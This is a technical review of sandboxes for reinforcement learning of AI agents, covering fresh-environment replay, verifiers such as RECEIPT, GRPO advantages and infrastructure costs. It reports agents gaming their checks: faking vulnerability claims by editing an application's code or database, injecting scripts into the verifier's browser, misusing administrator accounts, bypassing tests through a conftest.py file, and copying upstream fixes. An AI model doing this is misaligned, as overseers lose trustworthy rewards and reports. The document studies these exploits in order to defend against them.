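# The cost of fresh environments in reinforcement learning for agents

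## Rollouts, sandboxes and the two environments behind one reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own attempts. The model tries a task, a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the task is a mathematics problem, the attempt is a piece of text, and the program needs only that text to score it. But an agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools, runs commands, edits files and starts programs, so every attempt needs a computer and changes it. Engineers therefore run agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that they can create and delete by the thousand.

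A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the submitted result. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and divides training into a loop of three stages: rollout, reward computation and model update. The first stage needs a sandbox, and so does the second, at least for software and security tasks, because the only reliable way to score a program is to run it. How far the reward can be trusted depends on the condition of that second sandbox. The safest choice is a fresh environment, which is in its declared starting state and has not been used by any earlier rollout or check.

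### A coding task from image to reward

*One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba on training software agents, defines the task of fixing a bug in an open-source project by five things: a repository, the exact revision at which the bug occurs, a written description of the problem, an execution environment and a verifier. The agent sees the description, the code and the output of its own commands, but not the reference fix or the verifier's hidden results.

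The environment starts from an image, a stored filesystem that holds the operating system's files, the repository and the project's dependencies. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next in Amazon's sandbox service of the same name. A worker process requests a sandbox, and the service creates one from the task's image. The model writes a command, the sandbox runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. Zhao and colleagues allow up to 150 such actions and 9,600 seconds per rollout. Files and processes persist between commands, as the agent's work requires, so a package it installs early on is still there an hour later.

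When the agent stops, the trainer (the program that runs the whole loop) extracts a patch, which is the difference between the repository as the agent left it and the revision it started from. The trainer then obtains a second sandbox from the same image, applies the patch there and runs the tests. The first sandbox is the exploration environment, the second is the validation environment, and the check itself goes by the name of validation or grading. Only the patch passes from one to the other. Zhao and colleagues write the resulting reward for a patch *p* as

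$$r(p) = \mathbb{1}[\,p \text{ applies} \;\wedge\; \text{fail-to-pass tests pass} \;\wedge\; \text{pass-to-pass tests pass}\,]$$

The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass after the repair. The pass-to-pass tests already pass and are used to catch a repair that breaks something else. The reward is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

The Alibaba team's evaluator strips unsupported binary content from the patch, resets the new sandbox to the starting revision, applies the patch, and only then adds the held-out tests. Amazon's trainer also leaves test-configuration files out of the patch, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. As that case shows, the patch itself can carry an exploit into the second sandbox, but nothing else the agent did to its own machine can reach the tests.

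### A security task and its proof of concept

In a security task the agent usually submits an input instead of a patch. The input is a proof of concept, evidence that a vulnerability is real because it makes the vulnerability happen. *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of historical vulnerabilities, gives the agent a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix. The evaluator runs the submitted input against two versions of the program, one from before the fix and one from after it. Both versions contain sanitizers, extra checks that report when a program misuses memory. *CyberFactory* (2026) puts the verdict in one line, with *b⁻* for the vulnerable build, *b⁺* for the repaired one and *x* for the input:

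$$V(x) = \mathbb{1}[\text{crash}(b^-, x)] \wedge \mathbb{1}[\neg\,\text{crash}(b^+, x)]$$

An input that crashes both builds has found some other bug, and it earns nothing.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a model series from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a training reward based on this kind of check. Its developers match the crash against the sanitizer report for the known bug, and both the type of error and the place in the project's own code must agree. They did not trust a comparison of two builds, because a correct proof of concept still crashes the repaired build and scores zero if the official fix was incomplete, and unrelated changes between the two versions can also flip the verdict. The matching is simple text comparison, so it gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute, but the program still has to run somewhere.

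*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) studies agents that search for vulnerabilities. Each time an agent submits an input, a server copies it into a fresh container with no network, a memory limit and a timeout. The agent learns whether the input caused a crash and how many distinct crashes it has found so far, and it can then submit again. After the session, a separate verifier replays every saved input. A security rollout of this kind can need a new environment for every guess, whereas a coding rollout typically ends in one patch and one validation.

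Replay is more elaborate for a web application because the application keeps state from earlier actions. *RECEIPT* (Lyu, Shieh and colleagues, 2026) checks claims of cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another user's browser. During exploration the agent has the source code, a shell and the passwords of all the test accounts, and its changes to the application accumulate. For each submission, RECEIPT restores a separate copy of the application from a saved snapshot. It replays the attacker's requests over the network and the victim's clicks in a real browser, and it accepts the claim only if the script executes in the victim's browser. If the attack depends on a stored comment or an uploaded file, the replay must create it again through the application's ordinary web interface. Lyu and colleagues built RECEIPT to find new vulnerabilities, not to train a model,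 but it separates the two environments in the same way as the coding case.

### Containers, microVMs and the state inside them

Most of these sandboxes are either containers or microVMs, which differ in whether they share a kernel, the core of an operating system that controls memory, processes and hardware. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start fast and use little memory. DeepSeek runs ordinary software tasks in containers but prefers microVMs for security-sensitive ones, although they use more memory and start more slowly than containers. Huang and colleagues report a vulnerability task that shows the risk of sharing a kernel. The agent's attack commands, meant for a separate target machine, ran inside the agent's own container and crashed the host machine's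 kernel. Amazon stays with containers because, as Yan and colleagues explain, a microVM per sandbox on its cloud would require either whole physical machines or virtual machines nested inside others.

An image fixes only the initial contents of the disk. An environment's state includes everything that an earlier command can change and that can affect a later one. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a system for saving and restoring sandboxes, divides this into filesystem state and process state. Amazon's engineers track what they have seen test runs alter, including the time zone. Lyu and colleagues also include the data a web application stores. *TenonAgent* (2026), which releases idle sandboxes and rebuilds them later, lists the live state that a rebuild from files would lose, such as open network sockets and the memory of a running interpreter. Its controller keeps the sandbox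 running if a later action depends on any of that state.

| Part of the state | Examples | Where it resides |
|---|---|---|
| Files | edited source code, caches, temporary files | disk |
| Installed packages | a newer version of a library | disk |
| Settings | environment variables, time zone, files in the home directory | disk and running processes |
| Application data | database rows, login sessions, uploads | disk, sometimes memory |
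| Running processes | a background server, an open shell | memory |
| Process memory | loaded data, a program's variables | memory |
| Network connections | open sockets | kernel and process memory |

A new container from an image deals with every row at once, since its disk matches the image and its processes have just started. Restoring only the files does not, because, as Dong and colleagues point out, a process that survives the restoration still holds in memory the contents of files that no longer exist.

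### How several rollouts become one update

A single verdict says little about how to change the model. A task may be easy, in which case success means nothing much, or so hard that failure is normal. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that Amazon's training runs use, handles this by running several rollouts of the same task and comparing them with each other. Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ThunderSync*, a paper on faster agent training, give the usual form of the comparison. For rollout *i* with reward *rᵢ*, in a group whose rewards have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the weight is

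$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive weight makes the actions of that rollout more likely and a negative one makes them less likely.

If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25, and each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Xiaomi's trainer filters out such groups, although their sandboxes cost as much to run as any others.

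The same arithmetic explains why one wrong verdict does so much damage. Suppose all eight rollouts fail a task, but one receives a false pass and is rewarded anyway. The group should have had no effect, but that rollout now gets a weight of about +2.65, well above what a real success received in the example above. The comparison also assumes that all the rollouts started from the same state. If one started in an environment where an earlier attempt had left something useful, its higher reward is due to luck in which sandbox it was given.

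Running a group of rollouts for each task multiplies the number of environments needed. Amazon's runs usually use 32 rollouts per update, with eight for each of four tasks. Zhao and colleagues use 128. *MiMo-V2.6* reports 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts per update. If each rollout needed one environment for exploration and another for validation, an update of that size would use about 50,000 sandboxes. This is only a rough illustration, since Xiaomi's mixture includes visual and office tasks that a trainer can grade in other ways.

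Whether a slow sandbox delays training depends on how the trainer schedules its work. *Stale but Stable* (2026) defines synchronous training as training in which rollouts and updates alternate without overlapping. The learner, which computes the update, waits until every rollout in the batch has its reward, so one late validation can delay the whole update. Kang and colleagues found that the learner's processors were idle for 49.5% of each step in their own synchronous runs, though that figure covers all the waiting for rollouts and verification, including waiting for slow model output.

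Asynchronous training lets the learner work on finished groups while other rollouts continue. The rollouts can become stale, because the model that produced them may be one or more versions old by the time the learner uses them. Alibaba's team limits the lag to one update. Staleness can noticeably lower scores. At a fixed budget of 128 GPU-hours, Kang and colleagues found that asynchronous training scored 1.27 to 2.47 percentage points below their own method, which avoids staleness.

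A slow sandbox does less harm under this arrangement, but it can still hold up training. A trainer limits the number of rollouts in progress, and a rollout waiting for its sandbox counts toward that limit. If enough of them wait, fewer rollouts finish per hour and the learner eventually runs short of rollouts to train on. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes most large-scale reinforcement learning for language models as still synchronous. However, the accounts from Amazon, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Alibaba all describe asynchronous designs, so practice seems to have shifted, at least for agents.

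### The number of environments in production

Two operators have published totals for their own systems. Amazon's Sandman created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, or about 26,000 per run. The trainer in those runs graded patches in separate sandboxes, so probably about half of the total were used for validation. At DeepSeek, one unit of DSec, with around 160 machines, serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. DeepSeek's figure also includes evaluation and the construction of new tasks, so it is not quite comparable with Amazon's, which covers a set of coding runs.

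Requests arrive in bursts far above the average rate. Three million a day is about 35 per second, yet Huang and colleagues report peaks above 5,000 creations per second, and a single job may request 32,000 sandboxes. At Amazon, one group of runs averaged 1.8 requests per second, but the rate reached 132 when two runs started together. A new environment takes from a fraction of a second to many seconds to become usable, depending on the technology and on what the machine already has stored. Each environment reserves processors and memory while it exists.

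An operator at this scale may be tempted to clean a used sandbox and grade the next patch in it. If the cleaning misses an item in the table above, the reward could change. Does every check need a fresh sandbox, and how much does that cost?

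## What replay in a fresh environment guarantees, and what it does not

The argument for a fresh sandbox at every check has three premises:

1. Validation begins in the declared starting state.
2. Only the submission, meaning the patch or the proof of concept, crosses over from exploration.
3. The verdict depends on nothing except the starting state and the submission.

If all three hold, a change that the agent made during exploration cannot earn reward unless the agent also put it into the submission. Write *s₀* for the declared starting state, *s₁* for the state in which the rollout ended, *p* for the submission and *V* for the check. Grading in the agent's own sandbox computes *V(s₁, p)*. Replay in a fresh environment computes

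$$r = V(s_0, p)$$

and *s₁* has dropped out. Two rollouts that submit the same patch get the same reward, even if one of them rewrote half of its machine on the way. What the agent learned can still help it, because knowledge shapes *p*, and that is the purpose of exploration.

Replay in a fresh environment rules out only one way of getting a reward, and it does not guarantee that the reward is correct. *V* may still be a poor test, *s₀* may contain a mistake, and *p* may be a copy of someone else's fix.

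### How RECEIPT replays an attack

RECEIPT, the verifier for cross-site scripting, follows the three premises closely, and its developers, Lyu and colleagues, measured what each part contributes. They started from a simpler verifier that accepted a claim whenever the agent's script ran in a browser. A coding agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6) claimed 111 vulnerabilities in 27 web applications, and 10 of them were real.

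The researchers describe three ways in which the agent cheated. First, it wrote its script into the application's database, or edited the application's source code to create the flaw it then claimed to have found. Second, it used its automation code to inject the script into the verifier's browser tab, so that the application played no part. Third, it attacked from an administrator's account, although many applications deliberately let administrators add scripts.

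In RECEIPT, the agent can still do all of this in its exploration instance, but a claim counts only after a replay in a fresh environment. For the replay, the agent submits an attacker script, the address of the page the victim will open, and a list of the victim's actions on that page.

1. RECEIPT restores a separate instance of the application from a clean snapshot.
2. It gives every configured account with more privileges than the attacker a new password, which exists only in this instance.
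3. It logs the victim's browser in by itself and strips any passwords or session tokens from the submitted address. It also installs a detector function in the victim's page, together with a random token that is valid for this one attempt.
4. It runs the attacker script in another container, which can send web requests to the application but has no access to its shell, database or files.
5. It performs the victim's actions in a real browser. The agent can choose only from a fixed vocabulary, such as clicking, filling in a field, selecting, scrolling and waiting.
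6. It accepts the claim if a script in the victim's page called the detector with the right token. Otherwise it rejects the claim and sends the agent feedback.

Restoring a snapshot undoes the agent's changes, but the agent keeps its knowledge, and it may have read the administrator's password during exploration. If both instances had the same accounts, the agent could write that password into its attacker script, and the replay would succeed even from a clean start. RECEIPT therefore sets new passwords so that the two instances start with different credentials. An attack that gains higher privileges through a flaw in the application still counts, because the restriction covers only the credentials the script starts with.

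### A record changed in advance

Suppose a discussion site removes scripts from comments before it stores them, and one row in its settings table switches this filter on. The agent has a shell on the server and changes the row to turn the filter off. It then logs in as an ordinary user, posts a comment containing a script and opens the page as a second user, and the script runs. A check in the same instance would confirm the agent's claim.

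On replay, the settings row has its original value. The attacker script logs in and posts the same comment, but the filter removes the script from the comment, so the victim's page never calls the detector and RECEIPT rejects the claim. The agent cannot fix this by adding the database change to the submission, because the attacker script cannot reach the database.

Now suppose the site has another flaw, which lets an ordinary user change that setting with a forged web request. The agent can put the request at the top of its attacker script, and the replay correctly succeeds because a real attacker could do the same. An attack may therefore depend on altered state, provided that the submission itself changes the state using only the access an attacker would have.

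### What the evaluation measured

Lyu and colleagues tested RECEIPT on 95 targets from open-source web applications, with a limit of $20 and five hours for each. The agent received no hints about where a flaw might be. Fifty targets were the latest releases of their applications. The other 45 were older versions, each with a documented vulnerability that was disclosed after the model's training cutoff so that the model could not have memorised it.

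On the latest releases, RECEIPT accepted 30 findings, and the researchers confirmed all 30 by hand. Of these, 24 were previously unknown, and maintainers had acknowledged 12 by the time of writing. The same agent without the verifier reported 27 findings, of which 10 were real. Most of its false reports were mistakes rather than cheating. It fetched a page with a command-line tool, saw its own script in the returned text and reported success, although no browser had run the script. On the older versions, RECEIPT confirmed a real vulnerability in 22 of the 45 targets and the documented one in 16.

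A further experiment added RECEIPT's defences one at a time, on the same 27 applications as the simple browser check.

| Verifier | Claims | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Script must run in a browser | 111 | 10 | 9% |
| plus a fresh instance for each check | 67 | 13 | 19% |
| plus a restricted submission | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| plus separate attacker and victim roles | 14 | 14 | 100% |

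Replay in a fresh instance reduced the false claims from 101 to 54, but only 19% of the accepted claims were true. The agent could still cheat through the submission or through an account it should not have used, so a clean environment does not stop reward hacking by itself.

Each row of the table is a separate run, and the agent could switch to whichever trick still worked, so the measured effect of each defence depends on the order in which the researchers added them. No row removes the fresh instance from the full design, which would show most directly how much depends on it. The number of real findings also rose from 5 to 14 as the checks became stricter. According to the researchers, this is because an agent judging itself often stops early after accepting a false finding.

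This result may not carry over to training. Thirty correct verdicts out of thirty are encouraging, but if the findings are treated as independent, they are compatible with an error rate of up to about 9.5% at 95% confidence. The evaluation also used a fixed model, whereas a model in training makes many thousands of attempts, and each false pass makes the behaviour behind it more common. Training is therefore much more likely than this evaluation to expose flaws in a verifier.

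### Patches and crashing inputs

Alibaba's evaluator replays patches on the same principle. Zhao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false success. Replay stops verifier exploitation, in which an agent changes or bypasses the tests so that a wrong solution passes, but it does not stop solution leakage, in which the agent finds the project's real fix and submits it.

A copied fix is correct and passes valid tests in a clean sandbox, but the model has learned to look up answers. No check based only on *s₀* and *p* can detect this, because a copied patch may be identical to an original one. In unrestricted pilot runs, the Alibaba team saw agents search public code-hosting sites for the fix and connect their repository to the original project's. The team therefore scans each rollout's record for such searches, patch downloads and access to the exact revision that contains the fix. Confirmed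 cases score zero and stay in the total, because discarding them could inflate the result.

The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a two-version check for crashing inputs that uses a clean environment for each version. Sage S2.1 Flash is a 320-billion-parameter model from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several Chinese universities and institutes. In its security tasks, the agent writes and debugs code in one container, while the program under attack runs in another. A controller starts and resets the target program and passes inputs to it. The agent has no access to the scoring scripts or reference solutions.

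Sage's other kind of security task works without replay. The agent must obtain a flag, a secret string that it should be able to read only after a successful attack, and the evaluator compares the submitted string with the expected value for that attempt. A correct flag proves that the agent had the string, but not how it got it. Grading in a fresh environment would not help, so the check is reliable only if the agent cannot get the flag any other way during the rollout.

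### A faulty starting state

A fresh environment reproduces any mistake in *s₀*. Lyu and colleagues note that RECEIPT could accept a false claim if the snapshot contains something that a clean installation of the application would not. In the settings row example, if the person who prepared the snapshot had left the filter off, every replay would start with it off, and the false claim would pass each time.

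The two-version check for crashes has a similar weakness. A patched build that fails to start never crashes on any input, so any input that crashes the vulnerable build would pass, including one that triggers an unrelated bug. To guard against this, Sage's developers check before releasing a task that ordinary inputs work in both versions and that an input known to trigger the flaw does so only in the vulnerable one. They also run the scoring program on submissions it should accept and on others it should reject.

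The starting state may also reveal the answer. In one Sage coding task, an agent reached content from the task's repository through dependencies that the training software had installed. Every fresh copy of that environment would have had the same leak.

The tests that the grader adds can be wrong too. At Amazon, Yan and colleagues check each task before training by grading the reference patch, which must pass, and an empty patch, which must fail. Two tasks from the Django web framework failed this check because their official tests passed with an empty patch. An agent could have earned the full reward on them by doing nothing, even though the environment itself had no fault. The check takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours and runs once per task, while rollouts repeat the task many times. It probably uses the least sandbox time of any protection in this section, but it covers only the two patches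 it grades.

### What a submission can carry

The test-configuration file that an agent at Amazon used to bypass the tests was called conftest.py. Pytest, a widely used Python test runner, automatically loads files with that name, and code in them can skip tests or change the results that pytest reports. If an agent adds such a file to the repository, the file becomes part of its patch, and the grader installs the exploit in the fresh sandbox when it applies the patch.

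Amazon's trainer did not yet leave such files out during the four production campaigns that its engineers analysed, so the exploit could work. The engineers later searched 72,496 distinct patches from 56 of the 122 training runs. They did not search the other 66 runs, which were in cold storage. Ten rewarded patches contained changes to such files, but the engineers found that none of these changes had affected the verdict. The exploit therefore seems to have been rare in the runs they searched.

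Excluding one kind of file leaves other channels open. Yan and colleagues also saw patches that included their own stub packages, empty stand-ins for real libraries, and the verdict on those patches depended on which user account ran the tests. For the victim's half of an attack, RECEIPT lists what the agent may submit instead of what it may not. In the experiment above, restricting the submission raised the share of real claims from 19% to 44%, a larger increase than the fresh instance produced. Such a list suits a victim who only clicks and types, but it would be hard to write one for a patch, because a legitimate repair can change almost any file in a project.

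### Verdicts that change with the conditions

The third premise fails whenever the verdict depends on something undeclared. Amazon's engineers tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python repair tasks that people had checked for quality. They graded the reference patches, which should pass, while varying eight settings: the processor quota, the number of cores, the memory limit, network access, the user account, the size of shared memory, the time zone, and Python's hash seed. Two values per setting give 256 possible configurations. The engineers chose 16 that still separate the effect of each setting, and graded every patch twice in each.

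The verdict changed with the conditions for 15 of the 500 patches (3%). Network access caused 11 of these changes and processor limits caused 4. Another two patches failed consistently because of how their images had been built, two gave unstable results, and the remaining 481 passed every time. In SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks, the verdict depended on the conditions for a larger share of reference patches, 115 of 2,401 (4.8%). Separately, 22 tasks from one data-processing library ran out of memory at 8 GiB but passed at 16 GiB.

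Differences like these do not let an agent benefit from its changes as long as it cannot control the settings, but they make the reward depend partly on luck. For instance, two rollouts in a group could submit the same correct patch and get different rewards because only one grader has network access. Yan and colleagues report that none of the condition-dependent tasks from SWE-bench Verified was in their training campaigns, so they measured this risk but did not observe it harming training.

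The proposed remedy is to declare the conditions and then measure them inside the sandbox before grading. The declaration alone is not reliable. Six sandboxes labeled as having no internet access could all reach the internet, because the component that applied the label had not installed the block. In stored measurements from other sandboxes, the memory limit differed from the declared one in 116 of 7,514 readings.

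Interference from outside the sandbox breaks the premise more seriously. Each Amazon sandbox runs a small server that carries out the trainer's commands, and this server originally required no credentials. In a live check, the engineers used an unrelated sandbox to run commands in others. If an agent had done this to a sandbox that was grading its patch, it could have changed the files and the reward during validation, even if the environment started fresh. The engineers saw no sign that any agent had done so, but they had not audited for it. The server now requires a separate token for each sandbox, and network rules block most other machines from contacting it.

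### Valid results that fail on replay

Replay can also reject good work. If an agent installs a missing library and writes a repair that uses it, but submits a patch that does not include the library, the repair fails in the validation environment. The rejection is fair if the agent never declared the library, because anyone else who applied the patch would get the same error, but unfair if the agent added the library to the project's dependencies and the grader does not reinstall them.

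Some failures occur because the image does not match the revision that the patch assumes. In a test run of Amazon's current system, several images contained edits that were not part of the declared revision, so patches against that revision did not apply. The grader reverts such edits and tries again. It did this in about a quarter of gradings (165 of 640), all from six tasks. Without the second attempt, those patches would have scored zero regardless of their quality.

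A security exploit can depend on more history than a patch does. RECEIPT's attacker script can recreate a comment or an upload, but not an account that a moderator approved last week or data that a nightly job produces. The sensible solution is to include this state in the snapshot, where everyone can inspect it, but somebody has to anticipate that an exploit will need it. Lyu and colleagues attribute the 23 targets without a confirmed exploit to the agent, which either missed the flaw or could not build a proof of concept that RECEIPT accepted. They do not report the two causes separately, so it is unclear how many real vulnerabilities the replay rules excluded.

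### One false pass in a group of eight

A wrong rejection and a wrong acceptance do not have the same effect on training. Plain mean-centring is GRPO's comparison without the division by the standard deviation, and the resulting weight is also called an advantage:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If one rollout in a group of *G* = 8 failed rollouts gets a false pass, the average reward is 1/8. That rollout receives an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = 7/8, and each of the other seven receives 0 − 1/8 = −1/8. The only real success in a group of eight would also receive 7/8, so the update treats both the same way. It makes the actions behind the false pass more likely and those in the other seven rollouts less likely, including any rollouts that came close to a solution.

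Zhao and colleagues use a variant of mean-centring that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others. They chose it because successes on hard tasks are scarce and plain mean-centring slightly reduces their advantages. With one pass in eight, the passing rollout gets an advantage of 1 and each failing rollout gets −1/7. The variant increases the advantage of a false pass by the same factor as that of a real one.

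Wrongly rejecting the only real success in a group sets every advantage to zero, which wastes the group but does not push the model in a wrong direction. When the other seven rollouts pass, a wrong rejection can mislead the model because the rejected rollout receives an advantage of −7/8, but this happens on tasks the model already solves.

False passes do the most damage on tasks the model cannot solve. If 1% of failed rollouts pass by mistake, independently of each other, about 7.7% of groups of eight on such a task will contain at least one false pass (1 − 0.99⁸). The other groups, about 92%, have no effect, so everything the model learns from the task comes from false passes. If an exploit caused them, it becomes more common with each update.

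An average over all tasks can hide errors concentrated in a few of them. Amazon's engineers regraded the rewarded patches for the two faulty Django tasks in their largest campaign and found that 19.0% to 22.9% had not deserved the reward, depending on which corrected tests they used. Those wrong rewards made up less than 0.4% of all verdicts in the campaign.

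## How much a fresh environment costs and when it limits training

A fresh environment takes up time and resources in four ways, which are easy to confuse because one slow sandbox can increase all of them. The first is waiting time, the delay before a rollout or a validation can run its first command. The second is reserved machine time, because a sandbox ties up processors and memory for as long as it exists, even when idle. The third is load on services that the whole cluster shares, such as the one that assigns network addresses. Each new sandbox adds to this load, and a burst of requests can slow or stop other people's jobs. The fourth is lost learner time, when the GPUs that update the model have no finished rollouts to train on.

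The price of a sandbox and the delay it causes in training do not rise and fall together. A slow sandbox may not delay the learner at all if training is asynchronous, while a sandbox that starts instantly can still be expensive if the trainer reserves it for an hour as the model generates its next commands.

### Startup and per-action time

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divide the time that a rollout spends on its sandbox into four parts. For a rollout of *S* actions,

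$$T = T_{\text{create}} + T_{\text{ready}} + \sum_{i=1}^{S} T_{\text{action},i} + T_{\text{orchestration}}$$

Creation is the time it takes to provision the environment, and readiness is the further wait until the first command can run. Action time is the time spent running commands and returning their output. Orchestration is the delay that the coordinating software adds. The sum of these four excludes the time spent running the model and computing the reward. Creation and readiness occur once per rollout, so they matter less as the rollout gets longer, whereas action time grows with every command.

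The time an environment takes to become ready for commands is easy to overlook because the environment already exists. Amazon's sandbox service previously connected to each sandbox through a separate network route that the cluster had to set up first. Yan and colleagues found that when the container was already running, a median of 2.3 seconds passed before the first command succeeded. Connecting directly to the container's address cut this to 0.05 seconds.

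Graviet and colleagues timed four kinds of sandbox: single containers, hosted sandboxes, cloud virtual machines, and containers under Kubernetes, software that assigns containers to machines. They ran the same commands on each kind, 100 times per configuration. For a minimal command, the median cold start (the time from the request to the first command) was up to 110 times longer on the virtual machine, the slowest, than on the hosted sandbox, the fastest. On a heavier task that included downloading a repository, applying a patch and running tests, the gap between those two shrank to a factor of about 1.9 because the work itself took most of the time.

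A rollout of 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest kind and 42.5 seconds on the slowest. Over a million rollouts, the difference of 19.1 seconds adds up to 5,316 hours of worker time. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source framework for training agents, lists Daytona's price for a hosted sandbox with two processors and 8 GiB of memory as $0.23 per hour. At that rate, the extra hours cost only about $1,200.

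Five employees of Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, wrote the comparison, so its fast result for hosted sandboxes needs independent confirmation. They avoided provider-specific optimisations, such as fetching images in advance, which a production system would probably use. They also caution that the absolute times depend on the region, the hardware and what each machine had cached.

Their worker-hours also differ from reserved machine time, because a real sandbox sits idle while the model produces its next action. In traces from two of Amazon's production campaigns, rollout sandboxes were idle for 74% to 91% of their lifetime. A 19-second difference in sandbox work is much less noticeable in a rollout that lasts several minutes.

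### Cached and uncached images

Much of the delay in creating a container depends on whether the machine already has the image. If not, it must pull (download and unpack) the image. Yan and colleagues examined creation times for SWE-Gym tasks with compressed images of 1.3 to 8.4 GB. The median was 17.4 seconds when the machine had to pull the image (422 sandboxes) and 4.1 seconds when the image was cached (230 sandboxes).

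The engineers did not assign sandboxes to cached and uncached machines at random, so other differences could have contributed to the gap. However, the gap remained when they compared sandboxes created from the same image (a median difference of 18.2 seconds) or on the same machine (14.1 seconds). A pull probably adds more time than these figures suggest, because the analysis left out another 359 sandboxes that had longer pulls but no grading records.

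A slow image pull can also leave a task without a verdict. In a check of 280 tasks, Amazon's service allowed each sandbox 120 seconds to become ready, including the pull, and nine tasks ended without a verdict. Each job now has its own limit. Amazon did not adopt on-demand image loading, which starts a container before its whole image has arrived, because this requires an extra component on every machine.

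Even with a cached image, the creation time depends on how much protection the sandbox needs. In Amazon's tests, creating a single sandbox took a median of 2.2 seconds without network restrictions and 3.7 seconds with rules that block outgoing traffic and limit who can connect to the sandbox. A security task that needs both restrictions has the added delay at every check.

### The fixed cost in a short validation

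The same creation time can be negligible for a rollout and substantial for a validation. If creation takes *c* seconds and the work that follows takes *w*, creation accounts for *c*/(*c* + *w*) of the total:

| Work after creation | Cached image (4.1 s) | Image pull (17.4 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10-second test | 29% | 64% |
| 1-minute test suite | 6% | 22% |
| 10-minute rollout | 0.7% | 3% |

Validation times vary widely. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on NVIDIA's service for running rollouts, reports that evaluation takes from a few milliseconds, when a program can score the answer directly, to several minutes, for a full test suite. Checking whether one input crashes a program is probably near the short end. A rollout can take dozens of actions in one sandbox, but a validation often runs a single command and then deletes the environment, so setup is a larger share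 of its work.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the effect of slow container startup on throughput by assigning startup, the agent's run and evaluation to three separate groups of workers. One group starts containers for some rollouts while the other two run agents and evaluate results for other rollouts. A slow startup no longer occupies a worker that could be running an agent, though no individual rollout finishes sooner. The operator can also shorten the queue for startup by adding workers to that group alone, which requires more machines.

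### An example with 6,000 environments

Suppose 1,000 rollouts of a security task each submit three inputs, and the grader runs every input against the vulnerable and the repaired version of the program, with a fresh container for each. That makes 1,000 × 3 × 2 = 6,000 validation environments, besides the 1,000 in which the agents explore. At Amazon's median creation times, the total is

$$\frac{6{,}000 \times 17.4\ \text{s}}{3{,}600} = 29\ \text{hours} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{6{,}000 \times 4.1\ \text{s}}{3{,}600} \approx 6.8\ \text{hours}$$

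with an image pull and with a cached image respectively. If each input then runs for 10 seconds, the checks themselves take 16.7 hours, so with image pulls the grader would spend more time creating environments than using them. These are rough figures. The medians come from coding tasks, and a few very slow creations would raise the real total.

The 29 hours are a sum over many machines, so nobody waits that long. If the work is spread over one hour, about 29 containers are starting at any moment, or about seven with cached images. If the grader starts the two versions side by side, a rollout waits 17.4 seconds for each submission, or 52 seconds in total, compared with 12 seconds in total with cached images. The load on the cluster also depends on when the requests arrive. Amazon's service lets each source create at most 20 containers per second by default, so 6,000 simultaneous requests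 from one source would take at least five minutes.

Reserved machine time is the easiest of the four costs to price. Yan and colleagues used Amazon's public prices, at which a B200 GPU costs about $20 per hour. A sandbox with two processors and 8 GiB of memory costs about $0.10 or $0.20 per hour, depending on whether one divides the machine's price by its processors or by its memory. The 29 hours therefore cost $3 to $6, about as much as leaving 16 GPUs idle for 30 to 60 seconds.

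Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs over whole training runs. The estimate comes from three production campaigns and covers the sandboxes' full lifetimes, including the long waits for the model. In those campaigns, the trainer released the exploration sandbox before grading began. Amazon's current trainer keeps it until grading is complete, so the exploration and grading sandboxes now both reserve resources during validation, and their cost relative to the GPUs may be somewhat higher.

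Most of the reserved capacity goes unused. A sample of 198 of Amazon's sandboxes used an average of 10.5% of the requested processor capacity and 1.9% of the requested memory. Spot machines, which the cloud provider sells at a discount and can take back at short notice, can also reduce the bill. Peng and colleagues estimate that their system costs $0.109 per sandbox-hour on ordinary cloud machines and $0.022 on spot machines.

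### How much of the learner's time goes to sandboxes

GPUs cost much more than sandboxes, so how often the learner has to wait for an environment matters most. In three of Amazon's production campaigns, the learner spent 65% to 78% of its step time waiting for training data, even though training was asynchronous. Slow sandboxes could account for much of that wait, but slow model output and long test suites also cause delays.

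To separate the causes of the learner's waits, Yan and colleagues traced 3,734 learner steps, 1,568 from a production campaign and the rest from three controlled experiments. For each wait, they identified the rollout whose completion ended it, traced that rollout back through its phases, including any failed attempts, and measured how much of each phase fell within the wait. The time a sandbox takes to start therefore counts only while the learner is waiting.

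Getting a sandbox for exploration accounted for at most 0.9% of step time. The figures for validation in fresh sandboxes were higher:

| Runs | Getting a grading sandbox | Running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Production campaign, up to two test suites | 6.8% | 37.9% |
| Controlled runs for the prewarming experiment | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| Controlled runs for a comparison of grading methods | 4.5% | 8.4% |

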